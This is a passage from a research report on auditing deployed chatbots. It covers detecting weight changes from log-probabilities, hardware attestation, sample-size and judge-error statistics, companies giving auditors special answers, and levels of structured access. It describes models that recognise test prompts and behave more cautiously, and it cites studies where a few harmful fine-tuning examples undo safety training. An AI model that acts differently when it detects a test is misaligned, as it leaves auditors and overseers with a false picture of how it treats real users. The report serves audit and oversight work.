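Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These log-probabilities carry more information than the text, because a small change in the weights can shift them without changing which word comes out. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and save the log-probabilities. They repeat this several times, because the numbers vary slightly with the server's hardware and its other traffic. To compare two dates, they calculate

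*S* = average over tokens of |mean log-probability on date 1 − mean log-probability on date 2|,

and shuffle the samples to see how large *S* gets by chance.

In tests on small public models, this method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several hosts, including nine across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and two across four at Azure.

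The method doesn't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware. But combining it with refusal tracking could narrow down the cause of a change. If a separate filter started blocking questions about abortion, the probabilities the model gives after "x" wouldn't change, whereas retraining would almost certainly change them.

| Refusals on a topic | Log-probabilities after "x" | Likely explanations |
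|---|---|---|
| Rise | Shift at the same time | New weights or a new system prompt; new hardware by coincidence |
| Rise | Stay the same | A filter, or routing or instructions that apply only to that topic |
| Stay the same | Shift | An update that doesn't affect the topic, or new hardware |

This check was possible for GPT-4.1, which returned log-probabilities in 2025, but most endpoints don't return them. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the broker OpenRouter.

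Log-probabilities can also help show whether an endpoint runs a modified version of a known model. *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on 182 model variants from six families, using ordinary API traffic without choosing the prompts. A score based on the likelihoods of whole sequences of text, which required only one log-probability per token, separated a model's descendants from other members of the same family with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing.

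However, the score couldn't identify which descendant was running, and it failed when the provider used a system prompt designed to defeat it. It also didn't work without log-probabilities, although auditors who knew the prompts could still compare texts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reports that a text-only method found 80–90% of derived models in a collection of more than 600 models, and that 90–95% of its positive results were correct. The largest of those models had 4 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to leading closed systems. Kim and Lee recommend using this kind of evidence to decide what to investigate further, not as proof.

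### Proof from the hardware

All these tests infer the model from its output. The company could instead prove which model it is running. Cryptographic proofs, which Gao and colleagues discuss, let anyone check that a particular model produced an answer, but a 2022 system took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by a small image model.

Trusted hardware allows a faster check, called attestation. The company loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's operator. The hardware computes a hash of the model, a short code that would change if even one weight changed, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

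For a public model, the auditor can compute the expected hash from the downloaded weights. An 8-bit copy, which the statistical tests mostly missed, would have a different hash. For a closed model, the company can publish the hash without releasing the weights. The auditor could then confirm that the app and the API run the same checkpoint, or that the checkpoint hasn't changed since a safety test. Someone with access to the weights would still have to confirm which model the hash belongs to.

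Hardware attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If that was just the weights, the company could still add a system prompt or filter the response without changing the hash. A router could also send some users to another machine, so each response needs a signature that ties it to the attested model. If the company included the prompt, filter and routing software in the measurement, the auditor would know if any of them changed. But a hash doesn't reveal what a prompt contains or what a filter blocks, so the auditor would still need to read the prompt and test the filter.

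## Ruling out chance, grading errors and special treatment of auditors

Suppose an auditor has good evidence that an app and an API run the same model, but the app gives more guarded answers. The app's system prompt or filters may be responsible, but the gap could also come from chance, grading errors or differences between the accounts. The company could even be giving a known auditor different answers from the ones its customers get.

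### How many prompts an audit needs

The same prompt can get different answers because the decoding rule usually draws tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but the model's probabilities still shift slightly with the server's hardware and other traffic. An app can add more variation through routing and search. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes the model's behaviour. A model that refuses a borderline prompt 60% of the time at an ordinary temperature may refuse it every time at zero.

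The choice of prompts adds another kind of chance. An auditor who asks 50 questions about overdoses usually wants to say something about such questions in general, and a different 50 would give a different rate. Repeating the original 50 doesn't help with this. If *N* prompts each get *K* answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, the answers are worth about as much as

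*NK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 prompts, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 95. If 18% of them are guarded, the margin of error is nearly 8 points, but an auditor who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a margin of about 2.4.

Repeating each question a few times is still worthwhile. In an example where the questions range evenly from easy to hard, Miller calculates that asking each one twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

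Translations and paraphrases of one question are related in the same way. On a maths test that puts each question in several languages, Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. AI Forensics' 1,000 election prompts for Copilot were 100 questions in ten languages, so its estimate of Copilot's overall moderation rate is less precise than one based on 1,000 unrelated questions would be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

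To decide how many prompts to send, the auditor needs a guess at the two rates. Suppose the app gives guarded answers to 18% of prompts and the API to 9%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

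= 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.0819) / 0.0081 ≈ 222.

The auditor therefore needs about 222 prompts for the app and another 222 for the API. Sending the same prompts to both usually reduces the number, because a prompt that gets a guarded answer in one channel is more likely to get one in the other. Let *b* be the share of prompts with a guarded answer only in the app, and *c* the share with one only through the API. Then

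*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

In every row of this table, the app's rate is 18% and the API's is 9%:

| How the two channels relate | Guarded only in the app | Guarded only through the API | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 16.4% | 7.4% | 222 |
| Mostly guarded on the same prompts | 11% | 2% | 118 |
| API never guarded alone | 9% | 0% | 79 |

The 18% and 9% come from the Gemini results in Lipphardt and colleagues, but there they are the shares of pairs in which each channel was the stricter one, so they correspond to *b* and *c*. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 254 pairs. The study had 100, which gave it roughly a 42% chance of detecting it.

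*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does this kind of calculation and can account for prompts that are hard in both channels. It also adjusts for multiple comparisons. Without this adjustment, an auditor who tests 20 topics at the 5% level would get one false alarm on average even if the app and the API behave identically.

Comparing one channel against itself is a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If two batches from one API endpoint differ by 6 points, a 6-point gap between the app and the API is weak evidence that the two differ. An auditor who wants to report that two channels behave alike also has to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as "alike", because a small study can easily miss a large gap.

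### Correcting the judge's mistakes

More prompts don't help if the judge mislabels the answers. In Lipphardt and colleagues' study, the judges chose among four labels: the app was more moderated, the API was more moderated, both were equally moderated, or neither was moderated. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human label on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs, when picking labels at random would have matched 25%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 on moderation across the pairs of judges. The human labels are also uncertain, because two of the researchers produced them together and nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed.

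Questions with definite answers are much easier to grade. In their comparison of apps and APIs, Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with the software's grades on 98.7% of them.

When a judge makes mistakes at a known rate, the auditor can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of truly guarded answers that the judge labels guarded, and specificity is the share of truly direct answers that it labels direct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening:

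true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In an invented example, a judge labels 270 of 1,000 answers guarded. On a sample that people have also labelled, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.85. The corrected rate is

(0.27 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%.

As a check, if 160 answers are truly guarded, the judge correctly flags 144 of them as guarded and wrongly flags 126 of the 840 direct ones, for a total of 270.

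The correction widens the margin of error, because the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from the labelled sample. If that sample has 100 guarded answers and 100 direct ones, the corrected 16% has a margin of about 9 points, while the raw 27% appears to have a margin of less than 3. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so extra labels on direct answers help most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between guarded and direct answers.

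The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. This would happen if the judge had labelled only 10% of the answers guarded, because a judge with a specificity of 0.85 would label about 15% guarded even if every answer were direct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers' comments overlap, sets negative results to zero. A result far below zero would suggest that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from those on the labelled sample.

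Comparing an app with an API is harder, because the judge may make more mistakes on one channel's format. In the same example, suppose both channels truly give guarded answers 16% of the time. The app adds headings, warnings and offers of further help, which the judge sometimes mistakes for caution. The judge's specificity is therefore 0.85 on the app's answers and 0.95 on the API's.

| | App | API | Gap |
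|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Judge's raw rate | 27% | 18.6% | 8.4 points |
| Corrected with one average specificity (0.90) | 21.3% | 10.8% | 10.5 points |
| Corrected with each channel's own specificity | 16% | 16% | 0 |

The judge creates a gap of 8.4 points out of nothing, and correcting both channels with the same error rates makes it worse.

Something similar happened in a real comparison in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where AI judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the two judges put it about 12 points behind. The correction put it 22 or 33 points behind when it used the same error rates for both models. When it used separate error rates for each model, the intervals were too wide to be useful, because the judges could barely tell Gemma's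 right answers from its wrong ones. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

Lee and colleagues show that auditors can use one set of error rates for several comparisons if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. That seems unlikely for apps and APIs, whose answers often look different. The auditor should therefore label a separate sample from each channel and report the judge's error rates for each. Removing the formatting before grading helps, but differences in length and tone remain.

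### Memory, language, location and subscription

Most audits send each question in a new chat from an account with no history, although many users have months of it. To measure how much this might matter, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US paste 13 questions into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They also sent the same questions without any history to the matching models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

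Real users got much more varied answers than the API gave. When asked to recommend five companies, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts produced all four answers, including some that never appeared through the API. The researchers had chosen benchmark questions on which the API already varied, so answers to most questions would presumably vary less.

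This comparison can't show how much of the variety came from memory. The users' accounts also had the app's system prompt and other layers, and the same people didn't repeat the questions with memory turned off.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of personal context. Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated ten users through the API by putting past conversations or a user profile before 514 general-knowledge questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user with a chat history an answer that it hadn't given in ten runs without one. Gemini scored lower for the simulated users than in any run without added context. Text about the user can therefore change even factual answers. However, the past conversations came from a public collection and may have been more distracting than a real user's own.

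An auditor looking for the source of a behaviour should turn off the app's memory, because it adds text that the auditor can't see or control. But the finding then applies only to the app without memory. To check whether it also applies to users who have memory on, the auditor can add a few invented user histories and repeat the test with each.

The other differences between accounts vary widely in importance. In AI Forensics' audit, switching from English to German lowered the share of EU election questions that Copilot blocked by 62 percentage points. Location made no apparent difference to the filters of the Chinese chatbots that Ablove and colleagues tested from three places outside mainland China, but it could matter far more for a question about restaurants or local law. A subscription can change which model the user gets. Steel and colleagues' free ChatGPT account mostly received a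 smaller model, so an audit on a paid account may not describe what free users get. When comparing two channels, an auditor should keep all of these fixed, then change one at a time.

### The same health questions through ChatGPT and the API

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much answers can differ even without memory or personal settings. In April 2026, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. They asked each model every question three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API, for a total of 600 answers. They used temporary chats in ChatGPT and an empty system prompt through the API. GPT-5.4 could search the web in both.

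| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| School grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |
| Contains "I can't" or "I cannot" about its own role | 10% | 6% | 42% | 25% |
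| New medical concepts mentioned | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Several differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's and asked for more information. With GPT-5.4, they were harder to read and asked for less. An auditor who used the GPT-5.3 results to adjust API findings for GPT-5.4 would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

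A small measurement choice could also reverse a result. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 displayed a short introduction before its answer, but the API didn't return this introduction. ChatGPT's answers averaged 26 words more than the API's when the introduction was counted and 45 words fewer when it wasn't.

The medical content differed much less. The researchers measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of items two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. For GPT-5.3, the new medical concepts in a ChatGPT answer and an API answer overlapped by 0.615 on average, compared with 0.653 for two answers from the same channel. So most of the difference in concepts between a ChatGPT answer and an API answer was variation from one run to the next. The levels of care the answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency visit, did not clearly differ between channels beyond this variation.

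Live search made the answers far less repeatable. Two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question in the same channel shared 17–18% of the web pages they cited. The overlap between ChatGPT and the API was 10.9%. An auditor who collected one answer from each would see almost entirely different sources and might attribute the difference to the app, although two answers from the app alone would differ nearly as much. If the audit isn't about search, the auditor should turn it off where the product allows.

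In August, Pu and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. Its answers resembled those of ordinary ChatGPT but were easier to read, and 91% of them asked for more information. These answers came about four months after the others, though OpenAI's release notes listed no update to GPT-5.3 Instant in between.

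The findings on length and formatting are the most reliable, because software could count those features directly. GPT-5.4 identified the requests for information and the medical concepts, so its errors could have affected those results if they differed between channels. The study didn't assess whether the advice was medically correct, and it covered only one company.

Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religious identity and didn't recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. If that happened, an auditor testing from an account without personal information would probably miss it.

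### Companies that answer auditors differently

The checks so far rely on the auditor receiving the same service as a comparable customer. But a company could recognise the auditor and return answers that make its system look better than it is, which researchers call fairwashing.

*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for the APIs that some laws require platforms to provide to regulators. A platform knows that requests to such an API come from a regulator, so it can easily manipulate the answers. The paper proposes that regulators also scrape what the platform shows its users and compare it with the API's answers. It assumes that the platform manipulates only the API, so a mismatch can reveal the manipulation.

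If honest answers always match, the cost of this check is easy to estimate. When the platform alters a share *m* of its API answers, an auditor who checks *k* of them at random finds at least one altered answer with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

An auditor needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of catching a platform that alters 5% of answers, and 299 if it alters 1%. Queries used for checking aren't available for the audit itself, so an auditor with a fixed number of queries has to give up some precision to guard against manipulation.

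The method is harder to apply to chatbots because their answers often differ even when the provider treats auditors like any other user. An app and an API can have different prompts, filters and settings, and even one channel can give two answers to the same question, so a single mismatch is very weak evidence of special treatment.

A better test for a chatbot is to send the same prompts at the same time through the same channel from two accounts, one that the company knows belongs to an auditor and one that it has no reason to suspect. If the answers differ more than those given to two ordinary accounts do, the company may be treating the auditor differently. This test needs as much data as any other comparison. Detecting a drop from 18% guarded answers to 9% takes up to 222 prompts per account, but detecting a drop from 18% to 16% could take about 5,500.

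A difference between the accounts wouldn't prove deception. OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 depend partly on an organisation's earlier requests, so an auditor who has sent hundreds of prompts about weapons may face stricter treatment for that reason alone. The two accounts therefore need similar histories as well as the same subscription and location.

Hiding an audit can be difficult, because a company might notice a batch of benchmark questions even from an unknown account and switch to a better-behaved model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that platforms can easily detect audits, and proposes a second test. As well as checking whether the answers comply with the rules, the auditor uses prior knowledge to check whether they could plausibly have come from the system that users get. For example, a chatbot that answers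 every question about medication in an audit would be suspicious if many users had shared blocked answers to the same questions. A company could still pass by changing its answers only slightly.

### What official research interfaces leave out

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) provides some evidence from social media on how closely an official research interface matches what users see. Bekavac and Mayer ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. They then looked for the same posts through the research interfaces that the companies provide under the EU's Digital Services Act.

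Researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram posts were missing mainly because, for much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. This excluded 49% of the posts the test account had seen. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100 followers, which would exclude about 2.5% of those posts.

By March 4, 2025, only 77% of the TikTok posts were still online, which probably explains most of the loss. Political posts were more likely to be missing, with 54% still available compared with 79% of the others. A researcher relying on the official interface would therefore have underestimated how much political material users saw.

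The interfaces also left out much of the information attached to each post, including fields that appeared to record warnings or limits on sharing. Researchers got 17% of the fields that reached a user's browser on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. These figures are less certain than those for posts, because the TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison in July 2023 and the Instagram figure from a single post. Some of the missing fields may be of no use to researchers.

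For *Forgetful by design*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran 11 searches through YouTube's API every week for six months. The number of videos they could find from a given period fell sharply over time.

Bekavac and Mayer found missing data rather than false answers, and privacy rules or deletions by users can explain some of it, so none of this is evidence of fairwashing. But an auditor who uses an official interface can get a misleading result even if the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. Auditors would therefore still need ordinary test accounts to check any interface an AI company gave them. For chatbots, the most damaging omission would be the labels that show when a filter has acted.

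### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in an audit even if the company doesn't treat auditors specially. It may have learned in training to respond more cautiously to text that looks like a test, such as a multiple-choice question or an artificial scenario about a dangerous request. As with fairwashing, the auditor sees behaviour that doesn't match the model's behaviour in ordinary use. But this tendency is part of the weights, so it is a disposition of the model and would carry over to other products built on it.

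Even occasional recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises 30% of an auditor's prompts as tests and refuses half of those, but refuses only 10% of the rest. The audit would report a refusal rate of

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%,

more than twice the rate for users whose messages don't look like tests. If the model instead became more helpful when it recognised a test, the audit would understate how often it refuses.

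To separate the two explanations, the auditor can vary the account and the wording independently. These are invented shares of unanswered requests:

| Wording | Known audit account | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | 22% | 22% |
| The same requests as users might write them | 10% | 10% |

The account makes no difference here, so the company probably isn't singling out the auditor by account. Something is reacting to the text. It could be the model, or a filter or router the company set up to recognise benchmark questions. The auditor still has to separate blocks from refusals and check which model answered.

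Rewording a request to look less like a test may also change other features that affect the model's response. A benchmark question might state a harmful purpose plainly while a user's version leaves it vague, and a model could reasonably refuse only the first. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the request identical and changing only the cues around it, such as by removing the answer options or replacing an obviously invented company name. Even then, a change in behaviour shows only that the cues matter, not that the model has identified a test.

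Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a request looks like a test, which is more direct evidence that it has recognised one. Outsiders can't use this to measure how often models recognise tests, because many apps show only a summary of the reasoning, and a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

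## What kinds of access would isolate each layer

A company can switch off its own filter, read its own system prompt and look up which model answered. An auditor who could do the same would no longer have to infer each layer's effect from error codes, stock phrases and differences between channels. This is usually called structured access, which now means controlled access that goes deeper than the public gets without handing over the weights, though the term originally referred to restricting access.

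### From safe release to audit

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers release AI safely by keeping a model's weights on their own servers, deciding who may use the model and for what, and preventing users from copying or altering it. If a developer publishes the weights, users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-3 API was an early example of structured access. A smaller part of the proposal covers outside research. A researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results.

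For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers needed. Eight of the 12 said that APIs revealed too little about the underlying models. In one case they describe, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, then learned after publication that the model hadn't been trained with it. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs" that would identify the model, keep old versions available, return token probabilities and allow fine-tuning. They also wanted families of models that differ in one known respect.

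*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. It calls for white-box access, which covers the weights and everything the model computes, and "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and deployment details. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum, because this access lets auditors test the actual system and carries fewer risks, and it leaves open when an audit needs more.

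*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Even the lowest includes the system prompt, a helpful-only model and the ability to switch classifiers on and off. The second adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and the classifiers' results, and the third adds full access to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the audit to the whole company, including its governance records and staff. At the highest of its four assurance levels, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible yet.

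Most of these schemes rank access mainly by how much of the model's internals an auditor can see. To find which layer produces a behaviour, an auditor needs to see the software around the model at least as much. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, current system prompts and records of tool use, without the weights. Charnock and colleagues use the same word for token probabilities and limited access to internals, so an auditor promised "grey-box access" would need to ask which kind is meant.

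### Access to the layers around the model

A company could most easily provide the exact system prompt, including the blocks for tools, memory and search, along with the dates each version was in use. An auditor could then add the prompt to API requests without relying on a leaked copy that might be incomplete. If the app and the API still behaved differently, the cause would have to be something else, such as a filter or different weights. Disclosure would let rivals copy the prompt and show its wording to people trying to evade its rules, but users already extract many prompts. Charnock and colleagues class the system prompt as a minimal disclosure.

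An endpoint with the filters switched off shows how the model responds to prompts that a filter normally blocks. In the earlier example, a filter blocked half of 1,000 prompts, so the model's own refusal rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. With the filter off, the auditor could measure it. The switch also has to stop the app from passing flagged requests to another model, or the auditor may test the wrong one. If a single switch controls several filters, the auditor won't know which one caused a block. The main risk is misuse, because the filters would no longer block harmful answers.

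A company could attach a record to each response, listing the model that ran, the version of the system prompt, each filter's verdict and any text a filter removed, instead of switching layers off. Anthropic's stop reasons and usage data already provide part of this. A full record would show whether a filter blocked the answer or the model refused, but not what would have happened without the filter or prompt. If an input filter stopped the question, for example, the model never produced an answer to record. Including filter scores would also help attackers, who could reword a request until its score fell below the threshold.

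With all three kinds of access, the auditor still chooses the questions. Replaying real traffic avoids this. The company takes a sample of stored user requests, runs them again with one layer switched off and compares the answers. The results cover questions people really ask, from accounts with real histories. To rebuild a request, the company needs everything the model read at the time, such as memories and search results, and the same checkpoint and filters. The auditor also needs a replay with nothing changed, since some answers will differ by chance. In a long chat, the company can faithfully replay only one turn at a time, because a different answer might have led the user to write something else.

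Users' privacy is the greatest obstacle to replay. The company could run the replay itself and release only totals, but the auditor would have to trust the company's counts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to user logs among the problems that still need technical work.

### Access to the model itself

A fixed checkpoint lets an auditor tell a change in the weights from a change in the software around them. GPT-5's endpoint, for example, behaved very differently in conversations about delusions in August and October 2025. If OpenAI had kept the August checkpoint available, an auditor could have run it in October behind the same prompts and filters as the newer model. If the old checkpoint still behaved as it had in August, that would have pointed to the new weights as the cause. If it behaved like the newer model, that would have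 pointed to the software. The auditor would need assurance that the company was serving the old checkpoint, which hardware attestation could provide. The risks are small, though the company has to pay to keep an old model running, and that model would still have any flaws the company has since fixed.

Token probabilities let an auditor measure rare behaviour with far fewer requests. An auditor would need about 1,140 answers from each of two models to distinguish one that refuses a certain question 2% of the time from one that refuses it 4% of the time. The probability that an answer starts with the opening words of a refusal gives an estimate from a single request, though only a rough one, because a refusal can begin in many ways. These probabilities depend on both the weights and the system prompt, and an auditor can't use them to learn about a filter that screens the finished text. Charnock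 and colleagues warn that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out trade secrets such as the model's size.

A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. If the released model refuses 38% of an auditor's prompts with its filters off and the helpful-only version refuses 2%, refusal training probably explains most of the difference. If the helpful-only version tries to answer but gets the facts wrong, the released model may lack the knowledge too. The auditor still needs the released model with its filters off to see what it would write if a filter failed, because the helpful-only version has different weights. A helpful-only model is also among the riskiest things to share, since a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

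A model's internal activations can support claims that are hard to establish from its answers alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Testing its answers can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike.

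An auditor could use the same method to check whether an app passes a user's age category to the model. If a teenager and an adult send identical messages and the classifier can tell from the model's activations which user sent which message, some software must be giving the model age-related information. If the classifier can't tell, the evidence is weaker, because it may have missed the signal. Activations don't show what a separate text filter does, and an auditor could use them to reconstruct parts of the model.

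With fine-tuning access, the auditor can train the model further on chosen examples, which helps distinguish a model that can't do something from one that has been trained not to. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. When a refusal disappears that easily, the model probably had the ability already. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result doesn't show how often the released model refuses. Fine-tuning also lets the auditor make an unsafe model, which the company would presumably want to keep on its own servers.

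### Why the filter's share has no single value

Even an auditor who can switch each layer separately may not be able to say how much of a behaviour each one causes. Suppose a company provides one switch for the system prompt and another for the filter, and the auditor runs the same 1,000 questions in all four combinations. These are invented shares of questions left unanswered, with the effects in percentage points:

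| | Filter off | Filter on | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No system prompt** | 12% | 40% | +28 |
| **System prompt** | 20% | 44% | +24 |
| **Effect of the prompt** | +8 | +4 | −4 |

The two effects don't add up. Starting from 12%, the prompt alone adds 8 points and the filter alone adds 28, which would make 48%. The real figure with both is 44%. The difference is called the interaction:

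44 − 40 − 20 + 12 = −4 points.

To see where it comes from, assume that each layer can only turn an answer into a non-answer. The 440 questions that go unanswered in the full product then fall into four groups:

| Reason for the non-answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| The model refuses even without the prompt or the filter | 120 |
| Only the system prompt prevents an answer | 40 |
| Only the filter prevents an answer | 240 |
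| Either one would prevent an answer by itself | 40 |

Together, the prompt and the filter account for 320 non-answers. If the company removed the filter from the finished product, users would get 240 more answers, so the filter's share would be 75%. If it added the filter to a model with no system prompt, users would lose 280 answers, so the share would be 87.5%. The two shares differ only because of the 40 questions that either layer would stop on its own. An auditor could split those 40 equally between the layers and report 81%, but the equal split is only a convention.

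The right figure depends on the decision. A company thinking of removing its filter needs the 24-point figure, while a developer who uses no system prompt and is thinking of adding the filter needs the 28-point figure. An auditor can serve both by publishing all four rates.

The interaction can be negative even if the two layers don't target the same questions. Without a system prompt, the filter stops about 32% of the questions the model would otherwise answer. If it stopped the same share when the prompt was present, about 45% of questions would go unanswered, and the interaction would be about −2.5 points. Only the remaining 1.5 points are evidence that the prompt and the filter have similar targets.

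Interactions are also hard to measure. If the auditor used a different set of 1,000 questions for each combination, the margin of error on the interaction would be more than 5 points. Running the same questions in all four combinations can make the margin much smaller.

### How much deeper access adds

Since companies resist giving access, auditors need to know which kinds are worth asking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied this with three audit tasks. For each, they trained a neural network they call a probe to do the auditor's job. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the audited model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels gave it the model's scores or token probabilities, then the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's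 computation), starting with the one nearest the output.

| The auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer has substituted the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
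| Detect when a language model is lying | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first hidden layer the probe could see |

Access made little difference to the estimates of the fairness gap, reducing the error by 0.01 to 0.03. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

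The probe's ability to detect substituted responses depended heavily on its access. When it saw only the model's prediction, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the model's score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input keeps traces of the question that later layers lose. Even with everything visible, the AUC averaged only about 0.69.

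In the lie-detection task, the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. These figures are averages, and the probe for Mistral's model kept improving as it was given deeper layers.

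The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples.

The finding that access can be decisive comes from classifiers with only five input features, so it may not apply to chatbots. The researchers also gave their probes labelled examples of honest and manipulated responses, which a real auditor may not have. They varied access only to the model's own outputs and internals, and none of the tasks involved switching off a system prompt or a filter.

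The results suggest that the access auditors should request depends on what they want to find out. More queries may be enough to measure outputs, such as how often an app leaves questions unanswered. But the final text may not show whether something replaced the model's answer, and in that case collecting more text won't help.

### Games with planted behaviours

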